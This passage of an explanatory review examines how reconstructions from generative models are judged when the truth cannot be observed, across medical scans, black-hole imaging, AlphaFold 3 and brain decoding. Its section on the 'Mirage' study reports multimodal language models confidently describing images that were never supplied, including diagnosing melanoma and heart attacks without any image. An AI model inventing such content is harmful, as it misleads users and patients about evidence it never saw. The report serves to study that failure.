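They also tested five ways of enlarging photographs fourfold. Diffusion posterior sampling seemed to have the lowest average error, but some of its CHEM scores were unusually high. RAM, a general-purpose restoration network, had a higher average error but fewer unusually high scores. This evidence is weaker than the galaxy results because they calibrated on only 200 patches from 50 photographs and tested on 50 more patches. With so few calibration patches, a 99% margin depends on the one or two largest calibration errors.

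Finally, they compared CHEM with the pixel intervals of Angelopoulos and colleagues and with the null-space hallucination map. The table shows how much of one example image each map effectively covers.

| Map | Galaxy image | Enlarged photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Width of the pixel intervals | 98% | 85% |
| Null-space hallucination map | 47% | 16% |
| Ordinary error | 43% | 20% |
| CHEM, depending on the wavelet | 1.5–2.7% | 5.7–7.9% |

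CHEM flags much smaller areas, which would save a reviewer time if those areas contain the hallucinations. In the galaxy image, the top 1% of pixels in the CHEM and null-space maps overlapped 6 to 11 times as much as expected by chance, but the shared pixels were only 3 to 5% of those selected by either map. Nobody had marked the true hallucinations, so the comparison cannot show which map was right.

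### Do stated probabilities match what happens?

Bayesian methods can give a guarantee for an individual patient's scan, which conformal prediction cannot, and they need no calibration cases. A 90% credible region is a set of images that contains 90% of the posterior probability for one scan. If the prior and the forward model are correct, the true image lies in that region with 90% probability given that scan.

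Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024), in *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, checked how often such regions contain the true image. They slightly blurred small photographs, added noise, and restored them with five methods, testing each method 2,500 times.

| Method | 90% regions containing the truth | 99% regions containing the truth | Signal-to-noise ratio (dB) |
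|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written smoothness prior | 0% | 0% | 30.1 |
| Total variation | 100% | 100% | 31.7 |
| Small learned penalty | 91.7% | 94.1% | 32.0 |
| Learned noise remover | 90.7% | 93.1% | 33.0 |
| Diffusion model (DDRM) | 0% | 0.9% | 43.0 |

The diffusion model produced the most accurate images, but its credible regions almost always excluded the truth. So an accurate image is not evidence that the probabilities attached to it are right.

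The test is very strict, because a small misjudgment can make a region for a whole image fail. If the errors in 9,216 pixels are independent and follow a bell curve, and a method understates their variance by 5%, only about 2% of its 90% regions contain the truth. A result of 0% therefore does not show how overconfident the diffusion model was, and the uncertainty it gives for a single pixel could be less misleading. But the overall rate can also be right when regions are too large for some recordings and too small for others, as Thong and colleagues point out.

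In newer tests, Zach and colleagues ran three diffusion samplers on four inverse problems with artificial signals, and none gave calibrated samples. In the August 2026 particle detector study *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*, DDRM was again overconfident about what it filled in. Another diffusion method, DDNM, had the best balance of accuracy and calibration, so diffusion models are not always overconfident.

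### Why scans alone cannot expose a wrong prior

A Bayesian method's probabilities always agree with its own model, so Thong and colleagues argue that only outside information can test them. New recordings provide some. With m and n again standing for an object's measured and null-space parts, a prior predicts recordings with the probabilities

p(y) = ∫ p(y | m) p(m) dm.

If the prior is wrong about m, the predicted recordings will differ from the real ones, and enough scans will reveal the mismatch. But n does not appear in the formula, so two priors that match on m predict the same recordings however much they differ on n. No number of shortened scans can show which is right. For example, a prior may give the invisible lesion a 1% probability when 10% of patients have it. The method then reports a 99% chance of healthy tissue, but the tissue is healthy in only 90% of patients.

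Complete scans can reveal the error, but a check of average coverage may still miss it. In the earlier example of a lesion that often causes swelling, a system that ignores the swelling and gives every patient a 10% chance of the lesion is right on average. *Training Calibrated Conditional Generative Models with a Sample-Only Coverage Loss* (November 2026) notes the general problem that the prior alone passes such a check. Researchers cannot test the posterior for each recording directly, because a dataset usually has only one true object per recording. The paper's method instead adds a penalty for poor coverage during training. Of the penalties compared, only this one brought the model within the range expected of a calibrated posterior on all three imaging problems, and the accuracy of single images hardly changed. Training still needs pairs of recordings and true objects.

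### When the new patients are different

Conformal prediction relies on outside information too, because any margin for null-space content comes from complete scans of other people.

Everink, Tamo Amougou and Pereyra (2025), in *Self-supervised Conformal Prediction for Uncertainty Quantification in Imaging Problems*, show how far calibration can go without ground truth. They score a reconstruction by ‖Ax - Ax̂‖²/m, where m is the number of measurements. This is the error in the recording that the reconstruction predicts. Since the true x is unknown, they estimate the score as

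‖y - Ax̂‖²/m - σ² + (2σ²/m) div(Ax̂).

σ² is the variance of the noise, and the last term corrects for how closely the method follows the noise in the recording. With 900 noisy or blurred photographs for calibration, the regions contained the truth almost exactly as often as intended, and about as often as regions calibrated on true images. *Self-supervised conformal prediction for uncertainty quantification in Poisson imaging problems* (2025) extends the method to images built from photon counts.

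The method requires an instrument with no null space. If the instrument records only pair averages, the region around (5, 5, 5, 5) also contains (1005, -995, 5, 5), because the score does not depend on differences within pairs. Everink and colleagues state that the region can be unbounded in such cases. Calibrating without ground truth therefore does not bound the content that comes from the prior.

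When the ground truth comes from elsewhere, the guarantee holds only as long as old and new cases are exchangeable. Suppose the hospital that found a margin of zero shares it with a specialist clinic where 30% of patients have the invisible lesion. At the clinic, the margin is right for only 70% of patients, below the 90% target. The clinic's recordings look the same as the hospital's, so the doctors could not detect the problem from them.

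*Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows this with a medical image classifier. Coverage was correct on familiar data but failed when the researchers resampled that data to change how common each class was.

The clinic could reweight the calibration cases, an approach that *Quantifying Volumetric Risk* (2026) describes in its review of methods for outlining organs and tumours in 3D scans. It would count each calibration patient with the lesion six times (30% divided by 5%) and each healthy patient 0.74 times. The margin would then correctly rise from 0 to 1, but the clinic has to know that 30% of its patients have the lesion. If it calculated the weights from the recordings alone, every weight would be 1, because the recordings have not changed. Reweighting from recordings can correct for a visible difference, such as more elderly patients, but not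 for a difference confined to the null space. Heavy weights also make the margin depend on a few patients.

Another option is to widen the margins in advance. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports experiments on blurred, noisy and otherwise damaged photographs in which ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target under every shift. Versions with a built-in allowance for change had higher coverage, but they gave longer lists of possible answers, and a fixed allowance failed once the damage became severe enough. Someone also has to guess the size of the shift beforehand. In the lesion example, an allowance large enough for the specialist clinic gives every patient an interval from 0 to 1.

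The most dependable solution is to collect new ground truth. The *Pitfalls* paper recommends a fresh calibration set for each new setting. If a clinic gave one patient in 50 a complete scan, it would have 99 calibration cases after 4,950 patients. It would have to choose those patients at random, because people who can lie still for a long scan may differ from those who can't. The complete scans also take extra time, and the clinic would have to start again if it got a new scanner or if the kind of patients referred to it changed.

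## How are outputs judged when the truth cannot be observed directly?

Hospitals can collect complete scans for comparison, but astronomers have no complete picture of a black hole. A protein region without a fixed shape has no single correct structure, and nobody can see what another person is imagining. Researchers in these fields use substitutes for the truth, such as simulated objects or photographs that a volunteer has looked at, and each substitute misses some kinds of error.

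### A radio telescope with gaps

The Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) links radio dishes on several continents to make images of black holes. In April 2017 it observed the one at the centre of the galaxy M87, using seven stations at five locations. Each pair of stations records one wave pattern in the image of the sky, much as each value in an MRI scan does:

V(u, v) = ∫∫ I(x, y) e^(-2πi(ux + vy)) dx dy.

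Here I is the brightness of the sky, and u and v are the east–west and north–south distances between the stations, measured in wavelengths. Stations further apart record finer patterns, or higher spatial frequencies. The longest distances are about 8 billion wavelengths, which corresponds to detail of about 26 microarcseconds. For comparison, an orange on the Moon would look about 40 microarcseconds wide from Earth.

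Five locations form only ten pairs. Each pair measures new spatial frequencies as the Earth turns, but April 11, one of the best nights, had just 22 scans. That gives at most about 220 readings between distant locations, and the other spatial frequencies are missing.

The atmosphere also shifts the waves arriving at each station by an unknown amount, θ. Astronomers add the phases measured between each pair of stations in a triangle, so that these errors cancel: (θ₁ - θ₂) + (θ₂ - θ₃) + (θ₃ - θ₁) = 0. The sum of the measured phases, called a closure phase, is reliable, but each triangle gives one such number instead of three.

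Even so, these few readings determine the size of the object quite well. For a thin ring of diameter d, the signal at distance b is proportional to |J₀(πdb)|, where J₀ is a standard wave-like function that first reaches zero at 2.405. The M87 signal first dips near 3.75 billion wavelengths, which gives a diameter of about 42 microarcseconds.

A uniform disc 67 microarcseconds across would also produce a dip at the same distance, as would two points 27.5 microarcseconds apart if the stations were lined up with them. The shapes differ at longer distances, where a thin ring's signal climbs back to 40% of its maximum and a disc's to only 13%. Telling them apart therefore depends on readings at these longer distances, where readings are scarcest.

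### Separate teams and simulated targets

The EHT Collaboration knew that its members expected to see a ring. In the fourth of its 2019 papers on M87, it describes how four teams worked independently for seven weeks to make images. Two teams used a traditional method that builds an image out of points, and the other two searched for an image that fits the data and satisfies hand-written priors, such as smoothness. All four found a ring that was brighter in the south.

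The collaboration then simulated what the telescope would have recorded from a ring, a crescent, a filled disc and a pair of blobs. It tried tens of thousands of combinations of software settings on this simulated data and kept those that recovered the shapes well, so settings that turned a disc into a ring would have failed. Medeiros, Psaltis and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Image of the M87 Black Hole Reconstructed with PRIMO* that these general-purpose methods did not assume a ring and could have produced many other shapes.

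The two checks catch different errors. Comparing the separate teams' results can reveal a choice that only one team made, but all four teams worked from the same readings with the same gaps, so they could share an error, just as two half-maps of a protein can share a bias. Tests on simulated targets can reveal a false shape caused by the gaps, but only for the kinds of object and instrument error that somebody thought to simulate.

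### A thinner ring from simulations

Medeiros and colleagues used a different prior to fill the gaps. Their method, PRIMO, used principal component analysis to learn a set of basic patterns from more than 30,000 images of simulated black holes swallowing hot gas. It then looks for the mixture of 20 patterns, and the image size and rotation, that best fit the telescope's data. Because each pattern links coarse and fine structure as the simulations do, fitting the measured frequencies also fills in the missing ones.

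The resulting ring has a diameter of 41.5 ± 0.6 microarcseconds, in line with earlier estimates of 39 to 45. Its width is 9.6 microarcseconds, or at most 0.23 of the diameter. The 2019 analysis had only limited the width to at most about half the diameter.

The data support the diameter much more firmly than the width. In an idealised ring with a bell-shaped cross-section, increasing the width from 9.6 to 20 microarcseconds does not move the dip, but it weakens the signal at 8 billion wavelengths from 61% to 12% of what an infinitely thin ring would give. The width is therefore not strictly in the null space. But because there are so few readings at those distances, the width from the older methods depended mostly on their hand-written priors, and PRIMO relies on its simulations there.

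Part of the visual difference comes from smoothing rather than learning. The collaboration blurred its 2019 image with a bell curve 20 microarcseconds wide to match the telescope's resolution, while Medeiros and colleagues used a filter that removes only detail too fine for the data to resolve. Blurring a ring 9.6 microarcseconds thick by 20 would make it about 22 thick, roughly half the ring's diameter, so the two results are compatible.

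PRIMO also allows a direct comparison between prior and posterior. The data narrowed the range of possible strengths considerably for the patterns that matter most, but hardly at all for the weakest ones. One feature of the image, an extended patch below the ring, changed when the researchers used 12, 14 or 18 patterns instead of 20, and its brightness varied between random draws. Medeiros and colleagues note that simulations often contain such a patch and that it may be real, but they conclude that the data do not require it, which a reader could not tell from the main image alone.

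### Testing a theory with a prior drawn from it

Physicists want to use images of black holes to measure their masses and to test general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. PRIMO's simulations assume general relativity, and its reconstructions stay within the space of images that the simulations span, according to *Principal-Component Interferometric Modeling (PRIMO), an Algorithm for EHT Data I* (2022). Using the thin ring as evidence for general relativity is therefore partly circular, because the theory influenced the ring's reconstruction.

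How much this matters depends on the feature. The diameter comes mainly from the position of the dip, and methods without simulated black holes found nearly the same value, so using it in a test is reasonable. The width is more of a problem. Medeiros and colleagues use it to limit how far the bright ring can lie from the edge of the black hole's shadow, and that limit affects the estimated mass. They leave careful calibration of that step to later work.

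The charge of circularity has two replies. First, PRIMO can add and subtract its patterns in mixtures that no simulation produced, so its images are not copies of the training set. It does not even forbid negative brightness, though negative values made up only about 1% of the total in the M87 image. Second, the 2022 paper tested PRIMO on simulated black holes whose settings differed a lot from those in training, and it recovered them without large errors in the ring's diameter. These tests cover mistakes about a black hole's properties within the theory. To test whether PRIMO would thin a truly broad ring, researchers would need targets that break the theory's rules, such as a broad ring with the right diameter.

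Neural networks can make the dependence on simulations harder to see. In *Deep learning inference with the Event Horizon Telescope*, Janssen, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained networks on millions of simulated recordings to estimate a black hole's properties directly from the data. They concluded that the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way spins at close to its maximum speed. Such a network outputs a number for the spin but no picture that an astronomer could inspect. If the simulations leave out some of the physics of the hot gas, the network still interprets the data using only the spins and gas properties it was trained on.

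### A dispute about the ring itself

Some astronomers doubt that the ring exists. Miyoshi, Kato and Makino (2022) reanalysed the public data in *The Jet and Resolved Features of the Central Supermassive Black Hole of M87 Observed with the Event Horizon Telescope*. They found a bright core, a knot and a jet, and argued that gaps in the data and too narrow a field of view together produced the ring of about 40 microarcseconds.

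The collaboration replied that the reanalysis misunderstood its data and methods, and pointed to independent groups that had recovered the ring. One of these groups, Arras and colleagues, used a general prior about how brightness varies across space, time and frequency, and published its analysis in Nature Astronomy in 2022. On balance, the evidence favours the ring, because methods with quite different priors produce it and the collaboration's settings passed tests on objects that were not rings. But the disagreement shows that competent people can get different pictures from the same data.

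New measurements are a better check than another analysis of old ones. In 2018 the EHT observed M87 again with an extra station in Greenland, which filled some of the gaps in coverage. The images, published in 2024, showed a ring of about the same diameter, but its brightest part had moved by about 30 degrees. If the diameter had been an artifact of the 2017 arrangement of stations, it probably would not have appeared again. Astronomers could test the ring width in PRIMO's 2017 image the same way, by using the image to predict readings at distances between stations that only later observations measured.

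### Longer exposures of galaxies

Astronomers who study galaxies can use a more direct substitute for the truth, a longer exposure of the same patch of sky. In CHEM's galaxy experiments, the researchers had true images to compare with because they had added the blur themselves. In *Deeper, Sharper, Faster*, Park, Jo and colleagues (2024) compared a network's outputs with both true images and longer exposures. They trained the network to turn Hubble-quality images into images like those from the newer James Webb telescope, using Webb images to which they had added blur and noise.

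They applied the network to short Hubble exposures and showed four of the restored galaxies. Two of these contained small, point-like sources that did not appear in much deeper images of the same galaxies, made by combining many exposures.

Park and colleagues looked at the original short exposures and found that the pixels in those places were brighter than their surroundings. They suggest that the cause was unusually strong noise, faulty pixels or traces of cosmic rays. Because the sources started from something in the input, they conclude that the network did not hallucinate. As support, they report that it produced no such sources from artificially degraded Webb images or from images containing only noise, of which they generated 1,000 for each of ten random seeds.

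Their explanation is plausible, and it resembles the earlier example in which an instrument recorded (7, 5) by mistake and the software followed it. But if it is right, the network also made the glitch believable, because an astronomer would recognise a raw cosmic-ray trace more easily than a clean point of light that looks like a star.

The blank images also show a weakness of simulated tests. The network produced no false sources in 10,000 images, so the false-source rate for that kind of noise is probably below 0.03%. But the simulated noise followed a bell curve and contained no faulty pixels or cosmic rays, so the test could not have revealed the problem that appeared in real exposures. In real images that combine several exposures, noise in neighbouring pixels was also correlated, and the network turned it into faint structures around galaxies. Webb images did not show these structures.

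Longer exposures also leave some details unchecked. A deep Hubble image has less noise than a short exposure but the same blur, so it cannot confirm detail finer than Hubble can resolve. Webb can resolve finer detail, but in this comparison its images recorded infrared light and Hubble's recorded visible light. A galaxy can look different in the two, so a mismatch is not necessarily an error.

### Proteins without a fixed shape

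AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins and other molecules from their chemical sequence. The sequence is not a measurement of the shape, so nobody can check the predicted structure by running a forward model on it and comparing the result with a recording. Biologists can compare the prediction for a well-folded protein with an experimental structure. But many proteins have disordered regions that keep changing shape, so the correct answer for those regions is a range of shapes.

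AlphaFold 3 uses a diffusion model, which produces sharp local detail even when the positions of the atoms are uncertain. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that it can therefore invent plausible structure in disordered regions. In the paper's example, a large complex from the pores of the cell nucleus, experiments had not resolved 1,854 of the residues (the units of a protein chain). The previous version, AlphaFold 2, was not a generative model and usually drew disordered regions as long, loose ribbons, which biologists learned to recognise as a sign that no structure was known.

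To reduce hallucination, Abramson and colleagues added predictions by an earlier model, AlphaFold-Multimer 2.3, to AlphaFold 3's training data. The earlier model drew disordered regions as extended loops, and AlphaFold 3 learned to imitate them. The researchers found that the added data greatly reduced hallucination. When the software ranks several predictions, it also gives higher scores to those with more surface exposed to water, which favours loose shapes.

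Training AlphaFold 3 on the earlier model's predictions changes how it represents uncertainty. A long ribbon is not the true shape of a disordered region either, but few biologists would mistake it for one. Because the earlier model's predictions are not measurements, AlphaFold 3 can also learn their errors.

### What the confidence score measures

AlphaFold 3 gives each atom a confidence score called pLDDT, from 0 to 100. This is the model's estimate of LDDT, a score that compares the distances between nearby atoms in a prediction with those in the real structure. LDDT is the average of four shares: the percentages of distances that are correct to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. For example, if four distances are wrong by 0.3, 0.8, 1.5 and 5 ångströms, the shares are 25%, 50%, 75% and 75%, and the score is about 56.

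Biologists usually treat scores above 70 as confident and scores below 50 as a sign of possible disorder. A disordered region has no fixed distances to compare, so a low score there is a useful clue to disorder rather than an estimate of a calculable error.

The European Bioinformatics Institute's training guide *What AlphaFold 3 struggles with* says that hallucinated regions are quite rare and usually have confidence scores well below 50, but can look like ordinary helices. The low score may therefore be the only visible warning, and someone who looks at the shape without the confidence colours would miss it.

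*Model Quality Assessment for CASP16*, a report from a regular blind test of structure prediction, used 93 protein domains and found that AlphaFold 3 estimates its own errors better than AlphaFold 2 does. Those domains had known structures, so the improvement may not extend to regions without known structures.

### How often is the invented structure wrong?

The best substitute for the truth about disorder is DisProt, a database of curated experimental evidence that particular protein regions are disordered. *Critical Assessment of Protein Intrinsic Disorder Round 3* (Mehdiabadi, Del Conte and colleagues, 2025) compared 68 programs in a blind test, using proteins whose DisProt entries were not public when the developers built the programs.

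On one set of 319 proteins, the assessors used AUC, where 1 is perfect, to measure how well each program separated disordered residues from ordered ones. The best program scored 0.955. Scores based on how exposed each residue is in the predicted structure reached 0.950 for AlphaFold 2 and 0.947 for AlphaFold 3, a difference that was not significant. When the assessors used pLDDT, AlphaFold's own confidence score, AlphaFold 2 ranked 11th and AlphaFold 3 ranked 13th. Looking at the structures, they noticed that AlphaFold 3 often gave higher confidence scores in places where AlphaFold 2 had given low ones.

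These results are good, but they measure whether a program can find disorder, not whether it draws a false shape there. A lone helix sticking into the water is highly exposed, so the exposure score could correctly mark the region as disordered even if the predicted structure showed a false helix.

In *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, Gopalan and Narayanan (2025) compared AlphaFold 3's predictions with DisProt for 72 proteins that were more than 75% disordered, with 15 predictions for each. They counted a residue as ordered if its pLDDT was above 70 and as disordered if it was below. The predictions did not match DisProt for 32% of residues. Gopalan and Narayanan classed 22% of residues as hallucinations and attributed the other 10% to regions known to fold under some conditions. Among residues with a known role in biological processes, the hallucination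 rate was 18%.

The 22% is a poor estimate of how often AlphaFold 3 invents structure. It is inflated by ordered residues for which the model was merely unconfident and may have invented nothing. It is also lowered by the omission of false helices with a pLDDT below 70, the typical form of hallucination in AlphaFold 3. The DisProt annotations are incomplete as well, so some of the residues counted as ordered may never have been tested.

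The sample is small and deliberately unusual. Gopalan and Narayanan themselves warn that a single cut-off of 70 can mislead.

A larger study concerns AlphaFold 2, whose predictions fill a public database of more than 200 million structures. In *Fold or flop*, Sarti and Cazals (2026) counted how many neighbours each residue has in a predicted structure, because a long isolated helix has an unusual pattern of neighbours even when its local geometry is normal. They then compared predictions with DisProt for 273 proteins that had no experimental structure. In some groups of proteins with similar packing, AlphaFold 2 had predicted a definite structure for up to 80% of the disordered residues, mostly long helices.

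They also built a score for implausible packing and applied it to 23,393 predictions for human proteins. In 15.8% of the predictions, at least a tenth of the residues had high AlphaFold 2 confidence but a very low plausibility score. In 2.1%, at least half did. Three standard quality checks failed to separate these cases from real disorder.

Sarti and Cazals trained the new score partly on strange shapes that their own software had found in human proteins, and they state that they could not measure its accuracy in the usual way because the labels were imperfect. The 15.8% is therefore the rate at which two computer scores disagree, rather than a measured error rate. It still shows that the loose ribbons of AlphaFold 2 were less dependable than biologists often assumed. This matters for AlphaFold 3 because it was trained to draw disorder using predictions from a closely related model.

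### A shape that is right only some of the time

An ordered prediction for a disordered region may sometimes be right, because some regions fold when they bind to another molecule, and experimental structures tend to show them in that state. To allow for this, Gopalan and Narayanan added the usual partners of 17 proteins to the input. For 15 of them, more than 80% of residues kept the same classification, which could mean that the model was already predicting the bound structure without the partner or that it made little use of the partner when given it.

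Abramson and colleagues give a clearer case, the protein cereblon. Experiments have captured it both open, when it is on its own, and closed, when a drug molecule is bound to it. AlphaFold 3 predicted the closed form in both situations, and all ten samples generated without the drug were closed.

Repeated runs are a weak check here too. Gopalan and Narayanan found that confidence scores barely changed with the random starting point. *AlphaFold3 and Intrinsically Disordered Proteins* (2025) reports that for complexes of several proteins, AlphaFold 3 converged on the same structure in independent runs, whether that structure was right or wrong. It also reports that for single chains, AlphaFold 3's pLDDT scores identified disorder about as well as AlphaFold 2's.

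A more suitable test would compare a whole collection of predicted shapes with experimental data. *Advancing Protein Ensemble Predictions Across the Order–Disorder Continuum* introduces PeptoneBench, a benchmark that does this with several types of experiment on ordered and disordered proteins. Software can predict from the collection of shapes what an experiment would record, which makes a form of data consistency check possible again.

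Experiments on disordered proteins also have a null space, because they mostly record averages, and different mixtures of shapes can give the same average. If two parts of a protein are 5 nanometres apart on average, they may always be that far apart, or spend half their time 1 nanometre apart and half 9 apart. Combining several kinds of experiment rules out some of these possibilities, but there are still far more possible shapes than readings.

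### Photographs decoded from brain scans

In brain decoding, researchers show a volunteer a photograph, record the brain's response with functional MRI, and try to reconstruct the photograph from the recording. They know what the volunteer saw, so they can compare the reconstruction with the original. The difficulty is choosing test photographs that show whether the system can decode images it was not prepared for.

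Since 2023, some systems have produced very realistic images by combining decoders with text-to-image diffusion models. The decoder estimates numerical features of the photograph a person saw and of a caption for it, and the diffusion model generates an image to match those features. Many of these systems were trained on the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each saw up to 10,000 photographs of everyday scenes.

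Shirakawa, Nagano and colleagues, including the brain-decoding researcher Yukiyasu Kamitani, examined this success in *Spurious reconstruction from brain activity* (2024). They mapped the caption features of the photographs and found a limited number of clusters, such as scenes of one sport or one kind of animal. The test photographs fell into the same clusters as the training photographs, so a system could do well by recognising the cluster and drawing a typical member of it.

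They then tried the methods on a second dataset, which Kamitani's group had designed to avoid this overlap. It has 1,200 training photographs from 150 categories, 50 test photographs from other categories, and a separate test set of simple coloured shapes. The text-guided methods did worse on the new categories and failed on the shapes, often producing realistic pictures of something else. An older method from the same laboratory produced less realistic images but performed more consistently across the datasets. The older method's developers made this comparison, but the text-guided methods' drop in performance on new categories does not depend on it.

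Part of the explanation is mathematical. Many decoders use linear regression to get from brain activity to image features. Whatever the brain activity x, the predicted features are then a weighted sum of the features seen in training:

ŷ = a₁(x)y₁ + a₂(x)y₂ + … + aₙ(x)yₙ.

If a decoder can only output weighted sums of its training signals, and every training signal ends in two equal values, like (9, 1, 5, 5), then every output will too, and the decoder can never return (6, 4, 1, 9). Shirakawa and colleagues call this output dimension collapse. In their simulations, more varied training examples allowed the decoder to generalise beyond the clusters it had seen. They also found that caption features alone do not contain enough information to reconstruct a picture, since many photographs fit the same caption. They argue that many photo-like reconstructions may be mostly a mixture of classification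 and invention.

The usual test can hide this. In pairwise identification, software checks whether a reconstruction is more like the true photograph than like another photograph from the test set. Suppose the test set has K equally common categories, and a system always gets the category right but knows nothing else about the picture. It wins every comparison with a photograph from another category and half of those within the category, so its score is

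1 - 1/(2K).

The score is 75% with two categories, 95% with ten, and almost 99% with 40. A high score is evidence that the brain scan contained some information about the picture, but not that the position of a window or the colour of a coat came from the brain.

A stricter test is to identify which photograph a person saw from a known set. In 2008, Kay, Gallant and colleagues built a forward model that predicted a volunteer's brain activity for any photograph. They used it to pick out which of 120 new photographs the volunteer had seen, and were right 92% of the time for one person and 72% for another. Guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. The method invents no detail because it only chooses from a list, so it cannot show what a person saw if the right photograph is not on the list.

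### Imagined and dreamed images

Nobody can observe the image a volunteer imagines, so researchers usually ask people to study a picture and later recall it, then treat the studied picture as the truth. But a person may remember the main object and forget the background, or picture the object from another angle. If the reconstruction has a different background, nobody can tell whether the decoder invented it or the person imagined it. The same doubt applies to a reconstruction that matches the studied picture too well. Language models pose a similar problem because no written record exists of what their internal states mean.

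Koide-Majima, Nishimoto and Majima (2024) reported one of the best-known results in *Mental image reconstruction from human brain activity*. Their method identified the right picture in a pair 90.7% of the time for pictures people were looking at and 75.6% for pictures they were imagining. Guessing would give 50%, so the recordings contained information about the imagined pictures. But a system that could only distinguish two equally common kinds of picture would score 75%. The 75.6% score therefore does not show that the finer details of the reconstructed images were right. Shirakawa, Kamitani and others later reanalyzed the study in *Advancing credibility and transparency in brain-to-image reconstruction research* (2025).

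Decoded dreams are even harder to judge, because nobody chooses the picture in advance. Horikawa, Tamaki and colleagues (2013) woke three people about 200 times each as they were falling asleep and asked what they had just seen. They trained decoders on brain activity recorded while the same people looked at photographs. The decoders correctly identified which of two kinds of object a sleeper had reported about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

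A few words spoken by someone who had just woken up stood in for the truth. A report of "a woman in a street" can confirm that a decoder found a person, but not the face that a diffusion model would have to generate for her.

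## Does the same problem arise when the output is text?

Language models that can read images often describe a picture even when nobody has given them one. Such a description isn't based on any measurement, unlike a dreamed face that a decoder draws from a recording of the sleeper's brain. Every detail therefore comes from the wording of the question and from patterns the model learned in training.

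### Describing an image that isn't there

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them to language models without the pictures. One question asked what type of fracture was visible in a chest X-ray. The right response is to point out that the image is missing. The researchers used GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI, to check whether each answer mentioned a missing image or expressed any doubt. An answer that did neither counted as a mirage.

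The researchers tested versions of GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. On average, the models confidently described images that didn't exist more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models described nonexistent images 90 to 100% of the time. The problem was less frequent in the companies' consumer apps, but it returned when the question included a line stating that there was one attachment. These models are about a year old, so newer ones may behave differently.

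The invented details were often specific. When the researchers asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle. Gemini 3 Pro gave a number for a Texas licence plate and a count of 98 people in a crowd.

Without a recording, the posterior is just the prior, so the answer is a guess at what pictures usually accompany such a question. To see which guesses a model makes most often, the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" was among the most common single answers, but the model diagnosed some disease more often than it answered "normal". The diseases included many urgent ones, such as melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

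The prompt probably contributed to this tendency. It stated that there was one attachment and asked for a final diagnosis, and people who ask for a diagnosis often have a reason to worry. Medical images in training data may also show disease more often than images from an ordinary clinic. If a photograph of a harmless mole fails to upload, the model could still diagnose melanoma.

Software can prevent the simplest version of this error by checking whether an image has arrived. The error is harder to notice when a model receives an image but answers mainly from the wording of the question.

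### High scores without the images

Asadi and colleagues measured this by running standard tests of image understanding with and without the images. They divided a model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. Over six tests, four leading models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy. But lucky guesses raise this ratio. On yes-or-no questions, a model that guessed without the image would average 50%. If it scored 70% with the image, it would keep 71% of its accuracy, even if the wording of the questions contained no clues to the answers.

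Luck doesn't fully explain the results in the table, which are for MicroVQA, a test with 1,042 questions about microscope images. Each question has five options, so guessing would get about 20% right. The last column covers only the 240 questions that none of the three models answered correctly without the images.

| Model | Without images | With images | With images, 240 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
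| GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The selection of questions partly explains why the models in the last column appear unable to read the images at all. If three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions, so the filter also removes many questions whose wording gives no clue to the answer, while keeping questions whose wording points to the wrong one.

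The first two columns are more informative. Without images, GPT-5.1 scored more than twice the guessing rate, and adding them raised its score by 18 percentage points. Asadi and colleagues state that in every comparison, accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them. The Gemini 3 Pro figures here don't fit that claim, because the images added 37 points to a score of 32.

The researchers also trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. These came from the public part of a benchmark called ReXVQA. On the benchmark's held-out questions, the model outperformed all the leading image-reading models and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. It also wrote explanations that appeared to describe the X-rays, some of them indistinguishable from the benchmark's own.

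Unlike the radiologists, this small model had been trained on the benchmark's own questions. Its top rank shows that many of the answers can be inferred from the questions alone, but not that the larger models ignore X-rays. Tests of brain decoding have a similar weakness, because a decoder can score well by recognising the category of a photograph.

When the researchers told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests. They suggest that a model answering as if an image were present uses subtle patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing, but they did not examine its internal workings. Test designers who ask a model to guess will therefore underestimate how many questions it can answer without the image.

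### Turning activations into words

Asadi and colleagues could identify every invented image because they knew there were no images. Text about a language model's activations is harder to check. The natural language autoencoders that Anthropic introduced in May 2026 produce text of this kind. Training one involves four steps:

1. A language model, called the target, reads some text. The researchers record its activation, h, at one token (a word or part of a word).
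2. A copy of the target, the verbalizer, receives h in place of a word in its instructions and writes an explanation, z, usually four or five short passages.
3. A second, shortened copy, the reconstructor, reads only the explanation and estimates the original activation.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for explanations that lead to accurate estimates, and adjusts the reconstructor to make its estimates more accurate.

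The loss that training tries to minimise is the average squared error,

L = E‖h - AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the rebuilt activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained,

FVE = 1 - L / E‖h - h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. If returning the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructor's error were 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

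This loss does not require the explanation to be true or even readable. In some early experiments, the text became garbled while the score improved. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on explanations written by Claude, which is given a piece of text and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" as it predicts the next words. This stage alone brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Claude's guesses also give the verbalizer a prior about what explanations look like, and a penalty during the rest of training discourages it from drifting too far from this kind of writing.

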